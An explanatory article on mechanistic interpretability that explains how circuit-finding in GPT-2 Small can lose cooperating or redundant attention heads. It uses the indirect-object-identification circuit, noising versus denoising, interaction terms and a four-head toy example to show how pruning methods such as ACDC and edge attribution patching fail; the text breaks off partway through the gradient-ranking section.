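# Cooperating and redundant attention heads in sparse circuits: how heavy pruning removes heads that matter jointly

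## Attention heads, circuits and pruning

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour through its internal components. In language models, much of this work goes into finding circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. Researchers usually find circuits by pruning, which means disabling parts of the model, checking how much of the behaviour is left, and removing the parts that seemed to make no difference.

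Engineers also prune models for a different purpose, to make them smaller and faster. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that their own techniques generally slow a model down. They want a result small enough for a person to read.

A component that seems to make no difference when pruned may still matter. Two components can back each other up, so that removing either one changes little, or they can have an effect only when both are present. Most of the evidence on how this leads to faulty circuits comes from one task in one model, GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. With 117 million parameters, it is very small by today's standards, and people can study it head by head.

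### What an attention head does

GPT-2 Small takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. At each token position it keeps a vector (a list of numbers), called the residual stream, that initially encodes the token and its place in the text. Each of the model's 12 layers adds the outputs of its 12 attention heads to the stream, then adds the output of an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits.

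Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. From the stream at each position, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then uses those weights to average the values, transforms the result and adds it to the stream. The queries and keys therefore determine where the information comes from, and the values determine what information the head moves. A head is said to attend to a position when the weight on that position is large. Heads are usually labelled by layer and by number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

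Because every component adds its output to the same stream, the input to any component is the sum of all earlier outputs. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of layer $i$ as $y_i = f_i(y_0 + y_1 + \dots + y_{i-1})$, where $y_0$ is the embedded text. Each term in the sum is a separate connection, so researchers can draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output enters a later component's input. They can then alter one edge without changing the others.

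### The running example: indirect object identification

The sensible next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) call this task indirect object identification (IOI). It has become the standard test case for circuit finding. One simple way to solve it is to list the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. The team generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects.

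The main measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. A component that raises both logits equally does not change this difference, so the measure isolates the choice between the two names. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 Small has an average logit difference of 3.56 and gives the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. On a prompt with a difference of 3.56, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

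### Switching parts off

To ablate a component is to replace its output with something that lacks the information of interest. There are three common replacements:

- Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a kind of constant.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of reference prompts. It deletes whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever is constant. For IOI the reference prompts had three unrelated names, and the team averaged only within one template, so the grammar survived while the identity of the names and the repetition did not.
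- Swapped-input ablation (also "resample" or "interchange" ablation) uses the component's output on one particular other prompt.

The normal prompt is the clean input, and the altered one is the corrupted input. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) corrupt the example by changing the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes noising, which patches corrupted values into a clean run, from denoising, which patches clean values into a corrupted run. Noising tests whether the replaced clean values were necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether the clean values patched in are enough to restore it.

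Ablating a node changes the input to every later component, while ablating an edge changes it for only one receiver. To run a whole circuit on its own, Hanna and colleagues set each node's input to the sum of $i_e z_u + (1 - i_e) z'_u$ over its incoming edges. Here $z_u$ is the sender's output in the current run, $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $i_e$ is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. The result is the ordinary model on the clean prompt when every $i_e$ is 1, and on the corrupted prompt when every $i_e$ is 0.

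### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. At each step, they swapped a head's output along selected paths only. They identified 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven roles. The table traces the example sentence through these roles, roughly in the order the information flows.

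| Role | Heads | Attends | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | from "went" to the first "John" | a record at "went" that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | from the second "John" to the first | that the name is a repeat, and where the first copy is |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | from the second "John" to "went" | the same two facts, by way of the previous token heads |
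| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | from the final "to" to the second "John" | a signal that steers the name movers' queries away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | from "to" to "Mary" | the name "Mary", into the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | from "to" to "Mary" | the same name with the sign reversed, which lowers its score |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | varies by head | little in the intact model, more once the name movers are gone |

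The evidence is strongest for the name movers, which put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name. When the team fed names through these heads' value and output matrices, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Without the four S-inhibition heads, the name movers would copy either name. The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers' attention away from the subject (the "S"), John. Their signal carries the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, and the position has the larger effect.

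Other parts of the circuit are less certain. Wang and colleagues describe heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 as "fuzzy" members of their groups because their attention also spreads over other tokens. They only speculate that the negative name movers help the model hedge against confident mistakes by lowering the score of the right name. They also acknowledge that the cut-off for the backup group was arbitrary. This group contains eight heads with an effect above 2% after the name movers were removed. The total of 26 is therefore partly a judgement call, and it covers only heads because the team left the MLPs running throughout.

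### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues define three tests of how good such a circuit is, using $F(C)$, the average logit difference when everything outside circuit $C$ is off, and $F(M)$, the average logit difference of the full model.

Faithfulness is the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$. For the 26 heads it is 0.46, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's score of 3.56. Hanna and colleagues use a normalised version, $(m - b')/(b - b')$, where $m$ is the circuit's score, $b$ the model's score on clean prompts and $b'$ its score on corrupted ones. This is 1 when the circuit fully recovers the model's clean score and 0 when it does no better than the corrupted run. Other groups compare the whole output distribution using the KL divergence, which is zero when the circuit and model give identical predictions.

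These numbers are less reliable than they look. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that a circuit's score changes a lot with seemingly minor choices about the ablation. They note that Wang and colleagues defined the IOI circuit by its edges but tested it by ablating whole nodes. When Conmy and colleagues rebuilt the circuit edge by edge, it reached a logit difference of 3.24 against the model's 4.11, or 79%. They also used prompts from a single template, so the drop from 87% has more than one possible cause. Even so, anyone quoting a faithfulness percentage should state the ablation used.

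A circuit can be faithful without being complete. If a model contains two identical sub-circuits and either one is enough, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful but explains only half of the mechanism. The completeness test removes the same set of heads $K$ from both the circuit $C$ and the model $M$, and requires $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ to be small for every $K$ inside $C$. If removing $K$ harms the circuit much more than the model, the model contains something that the circuit lacks. Checking every $K$ is infeasible because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so in practice people sample them.

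Wang and colleagues show why the test is necessary. They built a circuit of 13 heads that left out the backups, the negative name movers and the three fuzzy heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. But when they knocked out all the heads in a role, the model performed far better than the 13-head circuit.

The minimality criterion tests whether a circuit contains unnecessary heads. For every head $v$ in the circuit $C$, there should be some set $K$ of other heads such that $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large. When $K$ is empty, this is the effect of removing $v$ alone. Other choices of $K$ matter because removing a head that has a backup may have an effect only once the backup is also removed. All 26 heads met the criterion, but the threshold was low, at 1% of the original logit difference.

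### What a sparsity figure means

Adding edges to a circuit generally makes it more faithful but harder to read, because there is more to explain. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes the usual aim as finding the smallest subgraph that keeps performance within a chosen margin, followed by a human explanation of its parts. Hanna and colleagues report circuits for GPT-2 Small that keep at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges.

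The required faithfulness can greatly affect circuit size. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares a standard model with an adversarially trained one, ranking edges by a gradient-based score. On IOI, the standard model needed 1,000 edges for 85% faithfulness, 4,000 for 90% and 16,000 for 95%. The adversarially trained model reached 95% with 2,000 edges.

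Papers usually report a circuit's size as sparsity, the share of the model's parts removed. This is $1 - |C|/|G|$, where $|C|$ is the number of parts in the circuit and $|G|$ the number in the model. The figure means little unless the reader knows which parts the writer counted. If the parts are heads, a cut of 90% leaves GPT-2 Small with 14 of its 144, just over half of the 26 that Wang and colleagues describe.

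Each head has three inputs (query, key and value), and each input receives an edge from the embedding and from every head and MLP in earlier layers, which makes 31,320 edges. The MLPs receive another 1,014 and the final output 157, giving the total of 32,491 that Hanna and colleagues report. Bhaskar and colleagues found an IOI circuit at 98.8% edge sparsity, which leaves about 390 edges. It was as faithful as a circuit that Conmy and colleagues' method found at 96.8% sparsity, which leaves about 1,040.

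The sparsity reported for a single circuit can depend heavily on the unit counted. The hand-made IOI circuit is 82% sparse by heads. Conmy and colleagues wrote it out as 1,041 edges in a graph of 32,923 (their count is slightly different), which makes it 97% sparse by edges. Each head is part of the circuit only at particular token positions, so Wang and colleagues also report that the circuit covers 1.1% of all head-position pairs, which makes it 99% sparse by that measure.

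Papers also define edges differently. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) counts 10,296 possible edges in GPT-2 Small, which matches a graph whose only edges are one into each head from every earlier head and MLP. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives each component a separate node at every token position and counts about 593,000 edges for one type of IOI prompt. Removing 98.8% of the edges would leave about 124 in the first graph and 7,100 in the second.

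### When a low score misleads

Pruning 32,491 edges to a few hundred requires a way to rank them. The natural method, ablating each part alone and measuring the change, can miss parts that matter jointly, as the MLPs of GPT-2 Small show. Wang and colleagues found that disabling any single MLP after the first had little effect on IOI, but disabling all eleven at once lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so that the model favoured the wrong name. Scoring the eleven separately and cutting those with low scores would have removed all of them and broken the behaviour.

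The same mistake can occur with attention heads, the components that most circuit work prunes. We therefore need to know when a low individual score leads a pruning procedure to cut a head that matters.

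## Why scoring heads one at a time misses joint importance

A single-head score is misleading when the head's effect depends on which other heads are on. Ablating one head measures how much it matters while every other head is on. In a pruned circuit, most heads are off, so the same head may matter far more or not at all.

### AND, OR and ADDER relations

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe three ways in which several components (the senders) can jointly affect a later one (the receiver):

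- In an AND relation, the receiver affects the output only if every sender is on.
- In an OR relation, the receiver affects the output as long as at least one sender is on.
- In an ADDER relation, each sender contributes its own share, and removing one loses only that share.

Cooperating heads stand in an AND relation and redundant heads in an OR relation. For two heads, A and B, the receiver's effect is:

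| A | B | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| on | off | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| off | on | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Attention heads only add their outputs to the residual stream, so an AND or OR relation has to come from a later, nonlinear step. Chen and colleagues built a toy model of this in which two heads each write 1 into the stream when on and 0 when off. An activation function then turns the sum $x$ into the output using ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. With $\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$, the output is 1 only if both heads are on, which is AND. With $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the output is 1 if at least one head is on, which is OR. With $\text{ReLU}(x)$, the output is the sum of the two contributions.

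### Noising finds AND members, denoising finds OR members

Noising starts in the top row of the table, with both heads at their clean values, and switches one off.

- AND: the output falls from 1 to 0 whichever head goes, so noising finds both.
- OR: the output stays at 1 because the other head is still on, so noising misses both.
- ADDER: the output falls from 2 to 1, so noising finds both.

Denoising starts in the bottom row, with both heads corrupted, and switches one on.

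- AND: the output stays at 0 because the other head is still corrupted, so denoising misses both.
- OR: the output rises from 0 to 1, so denoising finds both.
- ADDER: the output rises from 0 to 1, so denoising finds both.

Larger groups are harder to find. If three heads stand in an OR relation, noising any two of them leaves the output at 1, so even testing every pair would miss the relation. Noising detects an OR relation among $n$ heads only when all $n$ are removed together, and denoising detects an AND relation only when all $n$ are restored together.

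*How to use and interpret activation patching*, which sets out the two-head argument, also gives a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when it receives both words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, but denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head alone does nothing, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Restoring the neuron brings the answer back, because its clean value was computed from clean inputs. Denoising can therefore make a late component seem fully responsible for a result that also depends on earlier components.

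Most circuit-finding methods use noising. Chen and colleagues point out that this suits anyone who wants a small, faithful circuit. The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness needs every member of each AND and ADDER relation but only one member of each OR relation, since adding a second doesn't improve faithfulness.

### Removing one edge against two in GPT-2 Small

To look for these relations in a real model, Chen and colleagues used three existing pruning methods to extract IOI circuits from GPT-2 Small, running each with both noising and denoising. They labelled an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. Then they removed either one or two edges into the same receiver, repeating this 30 times for each receiver, and measured the remaining effect on the output in KL divergence, on a scale where removing both edges gives 0.

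| Relation | Both edges kept | Only the first kept | Only the second kept | Neither kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0 |

The damage from removing one OR edge is 0.01, and from removing two it is 0.28. For an AND pair, the first removal does nearly all the damage. For the two ADDER edges, the damage from removing each alone is 0.33 and 0.29. The sum, 0.62, is close to the 0.65 from removing both.

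This pattern partly follows from the labels, because an edge that noising missed was always likely to have little effect when removed alone. The joint effect of 0.28 is better evidence, since the labelling did not compare one removal with two. The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, it includes ADDER edges that the denoising circuit lacks, and these are mislabelled as AND edges. The team kept the two circuits about equal in size to limit this error.

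The three relations do not cover every case. Chen and colleagues mention XOR, where the receiver is active only if exactly one sender is on. Noising and denoising would both change the output of an XOR pair, so the pair would be classified as ADDER, even though removing both senders together changes nothing. In an earlier version of the paper, they also assume that the receiver connects directly to the output, because intermediate relations would make each one hard to isolate.

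In the IOI circuit, the AND relations mostly joined heads with different roles. Induction heads, for example, needed input from both duplicate token heads and previous token heads. The OR relations almost always joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. This pattern would be expected if redundant heads do the same job, but the evidence comes from circuits found by one pruning method on one task. It is unclear how common each relation is, because the proportions varied a lot with the pruning method.

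### A four-head example

Suppose a model has four heads, A, B, C and D, and its score on some task is $3 \cdot \min(1, A + B) + 0.5C + 0.5D$, where each letter is 1 if that head is on and 0 if it is off. A and B are redundant, so the model gets the same 3 points from either one or both. C and D add half a point each. With all four on, the score is 4.

| Head | Single effect by noising | Single effect by denoising |
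|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Pruning half the heads by their noising scores keeps C and D and removes the two lowest-ranked heads, which together supplied three quarters of the behaviour. The circuit's score falls to 1.0, a quarter of the original. Keeping A and C would have given 3.5.

Denoising scores do better here but still miss the best pair. They favour A and B, which together score 3.0, because they give full credit to a head that duplicates one already in the circuit. No fixed list of scores can solve this, since the value of A depends on whether B stays. Once A is removed, B's single effect rises from 0 to 3, so the result depends heavily on whether a pruning procedure rescores the remaining heads as it goes.

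The opposite happens if A and B cooperate, which we can model by replacing the first term with $3AB$. Noising then gives A and B 3 points each, so a cut based on it keeps the best possible pair. Denoising gives them 0 each, so a cut based on it keeps C and D and again ends up with 1.0.

### Single effects plus interactions

In the redundant version of the example, the effects of noising each of the four heads alone add up to 1 point, but ablating all four together has an effect of 4 points. The interaction between A and B accounts for the missing 3 points.

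This bookkeeping works for any set of heads. Let $E(S) = F(M) - F(M \setminus S)$ be the joint effect of ablating the set $S$, where $F(M)$ is the full model's score. Then $E(S) = \sum_{T} I(T)$, where the sum runs over every non-empty subset $T$ of $S$. For one head, $I$ is just its single effect. For two heads it is what remains after subtracting both single effects from the joint effect:

$I(\{A, B\}) = E(\{A, B\}) - E(\{A\}) - E(\{B\})$

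The interaction among three heads is their joint effect minus the single effects and the pair interactions. For a set $T$ of any size, the formula is $I(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T| - |R|} E(R)$. This expansion is a Möbius transform, which is standard mathematics. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) both apply it to ablations.

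For the redundant pair, the interaction is $3 - 0 - 0 = +3$. For the cooperating pair, it is $3 - 3 - 3 = -3$, because each single effect is already the full 3 points. Three heads in an OR relation have no pair interactions, and their entire joint effect is in the three-way term.

Measuring every term is impractical because GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets in total.

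Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured some of these terms in GPT-2 Small, including on the Greater-Than task, where the model has to complete a prompt like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating MLP 1 (counting from 0) lowered the model's preference for valid years by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, because each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other. MLPs 0 and 1 had an interaction of −0.286. A negative interaction is expected when a later component relies on an earlier one. Earlier work had described these MLPs mainly as a chain. Nobody had ablated them in combination before, so there is no independent result to check these measurements against.

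The same team ablated the heads in the IOI circuit and the rest of the model's heads, first separately and then together. Ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone, which makes the interaction −2.52. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact but push the model towards the wrong name when it is ablated. This pattern held on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts do not explain it.

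### Noising measures a pure effect plus an interaction

Noising and denoising can give the same head different scores. Vaidyanathan and colleagues work out exactly how the scores differ, using causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides an effect among the causal paths it travels through.

Let $Y(a)$ be the model's score on the clean prompt $a$, and $Y(a')$ its score on the corrupted prompt $a'$. Let $Y(a, M(a'))$ be the score on $a$ when head $M$'s output is replaced with its output on $a'$, and $Y(a', M(a))$ the score on $a'$ when $M$'s output is replaced with its output on $a$.

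- Denoising measures $Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$, which the team call the pure indirect effect.
- Noising measures $Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$, which they call the natural indirect effect.
- The mediated interaction is the second minus the first, $Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a')$.

A noising score is therefore the pure effect plus the mediated interaction. The pure effect is what the head contributes while everything that runs alongside it, meaning the incoming residual stream and the other heads in its layer, stays at its corrupted value. The interaction is how much that contribution changes when the surroundings are clean. (Readers who look up these terms should know that Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect, used the name for the denoising quantity.)

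The paper contains two kinds of interaction, and for a simple pair they have opposite signs. The mediated interaction is the head's effect with its surroundings clean minus its effect with them corrupted. The cross-component interaction, which is the $I$ of the previous section, is the head's effect with its partner ablated minus its effect with the partner intact. In a model with only two heads, these are the same subtraction done in opposite orders. With 3 points at stake, the figures for each head are:

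| Relation | Noising | Denoising | Mediated interaction | Cross-component interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 3 | −3 | +3 |
| AND | 3 | 0 | +3 | −3 |
| ADDER, 1.5 each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The mediated interaction compares a head with all of its surroundings, while the cross-component interaction compares it with chosen partners, so the two need not mirror each other in a full model.

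### When the interaction is large

Denoising measures how much the model's score rises when a head's output changes from its corrupted value to its clean one while the rest of the model runs on the corrupted input. Noising measures the score difference between the same two outputs while the rest of the model runs on the clean input. If the later layers respond linearly, the two measurements are equal. They can differ only if the effect of the head's output depends on the model's other activations, which requires a nonlinear response.

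Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the mediated interaction as $\delta_M^\top \bar{H} \delta_B$, where $\delta_M$ is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in its surroundings, and $\bar{H}$ is the average matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. The interaction is at most the length of $\delta_M$ times the length of $\delta_B$ times the greatest curvature in the region between the prompts. In the four-head example, the score rises by 3 as $A + B$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from 1 to 2, and that bend accounts for the whole interaction.

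Prompts that differ more should therefore produce larger interactions and make the two rankings disagree more. The team scored every head both ways and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when unrelated.

| Task | Corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | one word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 Small | 0.996 |
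| IOI | the names swap places | GPT-2 Small | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | the starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 Small | 0.513 |
| IOI | three unrelated names | GPT-2 Small | 0.509 |
| IOI | three unrelated names | GPT-2 Medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | the starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The drop from 0.919 to 0.509 is the most informative comparison because only the corruption changes. In the larger GPT-2 models, the two rankings are almost unrelated on these tasks.

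Closely matched prompts are not always the best choice, because they shrink the interaction partly by hiding the heads that take part in it. Swapping the names leaves a repeated name in the corrupted prompt, so the outputs of heads that detect repetition change little. Noising with that corruption would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, whereas noising with three unrelated names ranks one of them, head 5.5, second in the whole model.

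The formula also casts doubt on a common benchmark for circuit-finding methods, the Tracr models. These are transformers whose weights a compiler writes from a short program. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 of them and found practically no mediated interaction anywhere in 99, so a method that does well on such models may still fail on heads that interact.

### The interaction differs by head role

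Other researchers had already worked out the roles of heads in the IOI circuit, so these numbers can be compared with those roles. The table gives average effects on the logit difference over 1,000 prompt pairs, with three unrelated names as the corruption. The ranks order all 144 heads from most helpful to most harmful.

| Head | Role | Denoising (rank) | Noising (rank) | Mediated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
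| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 (4) | +0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | +0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | +0.544 (5) | +0.544 |
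| 4.11 | Previous token | +0.001 (62) | +0.451 (7) | +0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

All three name movers and five of the eight backups have a negative interaction, so noising understates their importance. The most extreme case is head 9.6, a name mover that helps write the answer, yet ablating it alone raises the logit difference. Pruning to the 26 heads with the highest noising scores would remove it, but ranking heads by the absolute value of their scores would place it ninth and keep it.

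The duplicate token, previous token and induction heads have almost no pure effect; their effect comes almost entirely from the interaction. Noising places all nine of them in the top 26, while denoising includes only 5.5. The corrupted prompts contain no repeated name for these heads to act on. Switching from noising to denoising therefore recovers some missing heads but loses others.

These are averages, and for 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than the average effect. A ranking based on a few dozen prompts could be quite different.

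A negative mediated interaction does not identify which heads a head is redundant with, though it might suggest the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested for redundancy with the three name movers by ablating them and measuring each backup head's effect again. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 have negative interactions and behave like name movers, but their effects changed by less than 0.02. The effect of head 10.2, whose mediated interaction is only −0.074, rose from +0.05 to +0.31. The effect of head 11.2, whose mediated interaction is almost exactly zero, rose from −0.36 to +0.24.

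The cross-component interaction identifies the partner, but its sign indicates AND or OR only when both heads help the task. All 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, previous token or induction head had negative interactions, as the AND relation predicts. The largest in magnitude was −0.503, between 8.6 and 5.5. All eight pairings of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover had positive interactions, which would mean redundancy if both heads were helpful. Here they mean that the negative name movers do less harm without S-inhibition. Ablating 8.6 changed the noising effect of 10.7 from −1.25 to −0.62, and this reduction in harm counts as a positive change.

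### Dormant backups and irrelevant heads

Gong and colleagues prove that no score computed one head at a time on the unablated model can find redundant heads in the extreme case, where a backup is fully dormant until another head is gone. Their proof covers all of what they call intact-state scores, which are based on a head's activation, the gradient of the output with respect to it, and the effect of ablating that head alone.

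The four-head example gives a simple instance. Treat A as the primary head and B as its backup, and add a fifth head, E, which is always on and does nothing. In the intact model:

- B and E both have an activation of 1.
- Both have a gradient of 0. Nudging B moves $A + B$ slightly away from 2, where the score is flat.
- Ablating either one alone changes nothing.

Any formula that uses only these three numbers must give B and E the same score. Once A is removed, ablating B lowers performance by 3 points, while ablating E still has no effect. Measurements on the intact model did not contain the information that separates B from E, so more prompts or a better formula would not have helped.

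The expansion into interactions explains why removing A works. Once a set of heads is gone, another head's effect equals its single effect plus every interaction that links it to members of that set. For B this is $0 + 3$. Each candidate has seven such interactions with the three name movers, and comparing the candidate's effect before and after their removal gives the sum of all seven. Gong and colleagues build their recovery method, conditional co-ablation, on this comparison.

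Real backups are less extreme. In GPT-2 Small, Gong and colleagues found that ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Ablating them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. But several backups also have small effects of their own in the intact model, so scores measured there can partly detect them. Four such scores ranked a random backup above a random other head 58% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Conditional co-ablation did so 94% of the time.

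The proof also doesn't rule out denoising, which runs on the corrupted prompt and so is not an intact-state score. In the example, denoising finds B immediately. Comparing heads with each other can also help. A co-activation score, which identifies heads that fire together without needing ablation, reached 93% on the same test, but it was worse at choosing a set of heads whose removal had the same effect as removing the real backups.

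## How each pruning procedure loses jointly important heads

A misleading score does harm only when a procedure deletes something because of it, and the main circuit-finding procedures do this in different ways. Greedy removal tests edges one at a time and deletes those that seem unimportant. Gradient ranking scores every edge at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Learned masks adjust all the edges together by gradient descent. The best-known versions date from 2023 and 2024, but recent reviews still present them as the standard tools. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) uses the greedy method as its example of automated circuit discovery, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) covers the gradient methods.

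The four-head example shows how the pruning procedures differ. Its score is $3 \cdot \min(1, A + B) + 0.5C + 0.5D$, so A and B are redundant, and C and D add half a point each. Suppose each head has only one edge, to the output, so that cutting it removes the head. The best two-head circuit contains either A or B and either C or D, and scores 3.5 out of 4.

### Greedy removal

Conmy and colleagues automated the way researchers prune by hand in an algorithm called ACDC (automatic circuit discovery):

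1. Start with $H$, a copy of the full graph $G$, and order its nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace its activation with the value from the corrupted prompt. Call the result $H_{\text{new}}$.
3. If $D_{KL}(G \| H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G \| H) < \tau$, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.
4. Go on to the next edge, leaving all earlier deletions in place.

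Here $D_{KL}(G \| H)$ is the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the pruned model's. The threshold $\tau$ controls sparsity only indirectly, because the user cannot specify the number of edges.

We can run ACDC on the example using the fall in score instead of KL divergence, with $\tau = 0.4$. By default, ACDC goes from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower, so if the four heads share a layer, it tests D first. Removing D lowers the score by 0.5, so ACDC keeps it, and it keeps C too. Removing B doesn't lower the score, so ACDC deletes it. Removing A would now lower the score by 3, so A stays. The circuit is A, C and D, which still scores 4. In the opposite order, ACDC would have kept B and deleted A. With three or more redundant heads, it deletes all but the last one it tests.

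Raising $\tau$ to 0.6 removes C and D as well, leaving A alone with 3 points. The threshold limits the loss at each step but not the total, so many small losses can add up. No value of $\tau$ gives a two-head circuit here.

ACDC tests each edge on a graph that already lacks the deleted ones, so it keeps one of the redundant pair. Bhaskar and colleagues' criticism that ACDC fails to capture interactions between edges is therefore a little too strong. But ACDC never goes back to a deleted edge, so which of the pair it keeps depends on the order of testing.

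The default order is poorly suited to IOI because ACDC tests the edges to the output from six of the eight backup name movers (11.9, 11.2, 10.10, 10.6, 10.2 and 10.1) before those from any name mover. All three name movers are still connected to the output during these tests, which is when the backups matter least. Conmy and colleagues noticed an effect of the order in only one of their experiments, on the induction task, where the model has to continue a repeated sequence.

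ACDC also tends to lose heads that lower the score. If the measure is logit difference, deleting a negative name mover raises the score, so the deletion passes any threshold. Conmy and colleagues never recovered these heads with that measure, and with KL divergence they recovered them only at very small thresholds. They also tried requiring the circuit to match the model's logit difference of about 3.55. In one run, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, and whether a component survived depended on whether that value was above or below the target when ACDC tested the component.

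ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it tests. The algorithm above visits each edge once, so the number of passes grows linearly with the number of edges, as Bhaskar and colleagues state, or roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write instead that it grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

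### Gradient ranking

Edge attribution patching, which Syed and colleagues introduced as a faster alternative, estimates the effect of ablating an edge without doing the ablation. For an edge with activation $e_{\text{clean}}$ on the clean prompt and $e_{\text{corr}}$ on the corrupted one, the score is

$$\left| (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}} \right|$$

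where $L$ is the measure of behaviour, such as logit difference. The gradient gives the change in $L$ for a tiny change in the edge, and the formula assumes that $L$ keeps changing at this rate all the way to the corrupted value. The procedure averages the score over many prompt pairs and keeps the $k$ highest-scoring edges. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge in the model.

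In the four-head example, the gradients of A and B are 0 because a small change to either head does not affect the score when both are on. The gradients of C and D are 0.5, so keeping the top two edges leaves C and D, with a score of 1.0. Unlike ACDC, this procedure never rescores B after removing A, so it removes both.

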